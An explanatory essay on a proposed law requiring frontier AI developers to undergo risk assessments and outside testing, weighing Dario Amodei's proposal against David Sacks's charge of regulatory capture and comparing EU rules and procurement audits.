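In November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The law would also let the government block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

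A developer can currently leave out a tester, shorten the test or end an agreement, because testing is voluntary. If such a law required outside testing, a developer could face penalties for doing any of these. The power to block training would also let the government act before a dangerous model exists, whereas an EU recall comes after release.

US government export controls have already forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A law on testing could set out in advance what evidence justifies forcing a model off the market and how a company can get it back on.

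David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, for instance by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. The objection has some force against compulsory testing. Anthropic already works with several outside evaluators, so a requirement would change less for it than for a competitor that has none. A $300,000 assessment would also take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget.

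Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the duty only to the most capable models. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed it would cover just 5 to 15 companies. Public money for smaller developers' tests would help too. Sacks's objection is hard to reconcile with the proposed power to block training, which the government could use against Anthropic as easily as against a start-up.

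Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start more modestly, by requiring audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would create demand for auditors without a general mandate, but it wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to governments. They also warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. Such a deal would be a much clearer case of regulatory capture than mandatory testing, because the companies would gain legal protection while the public learned almost nothing about their models.
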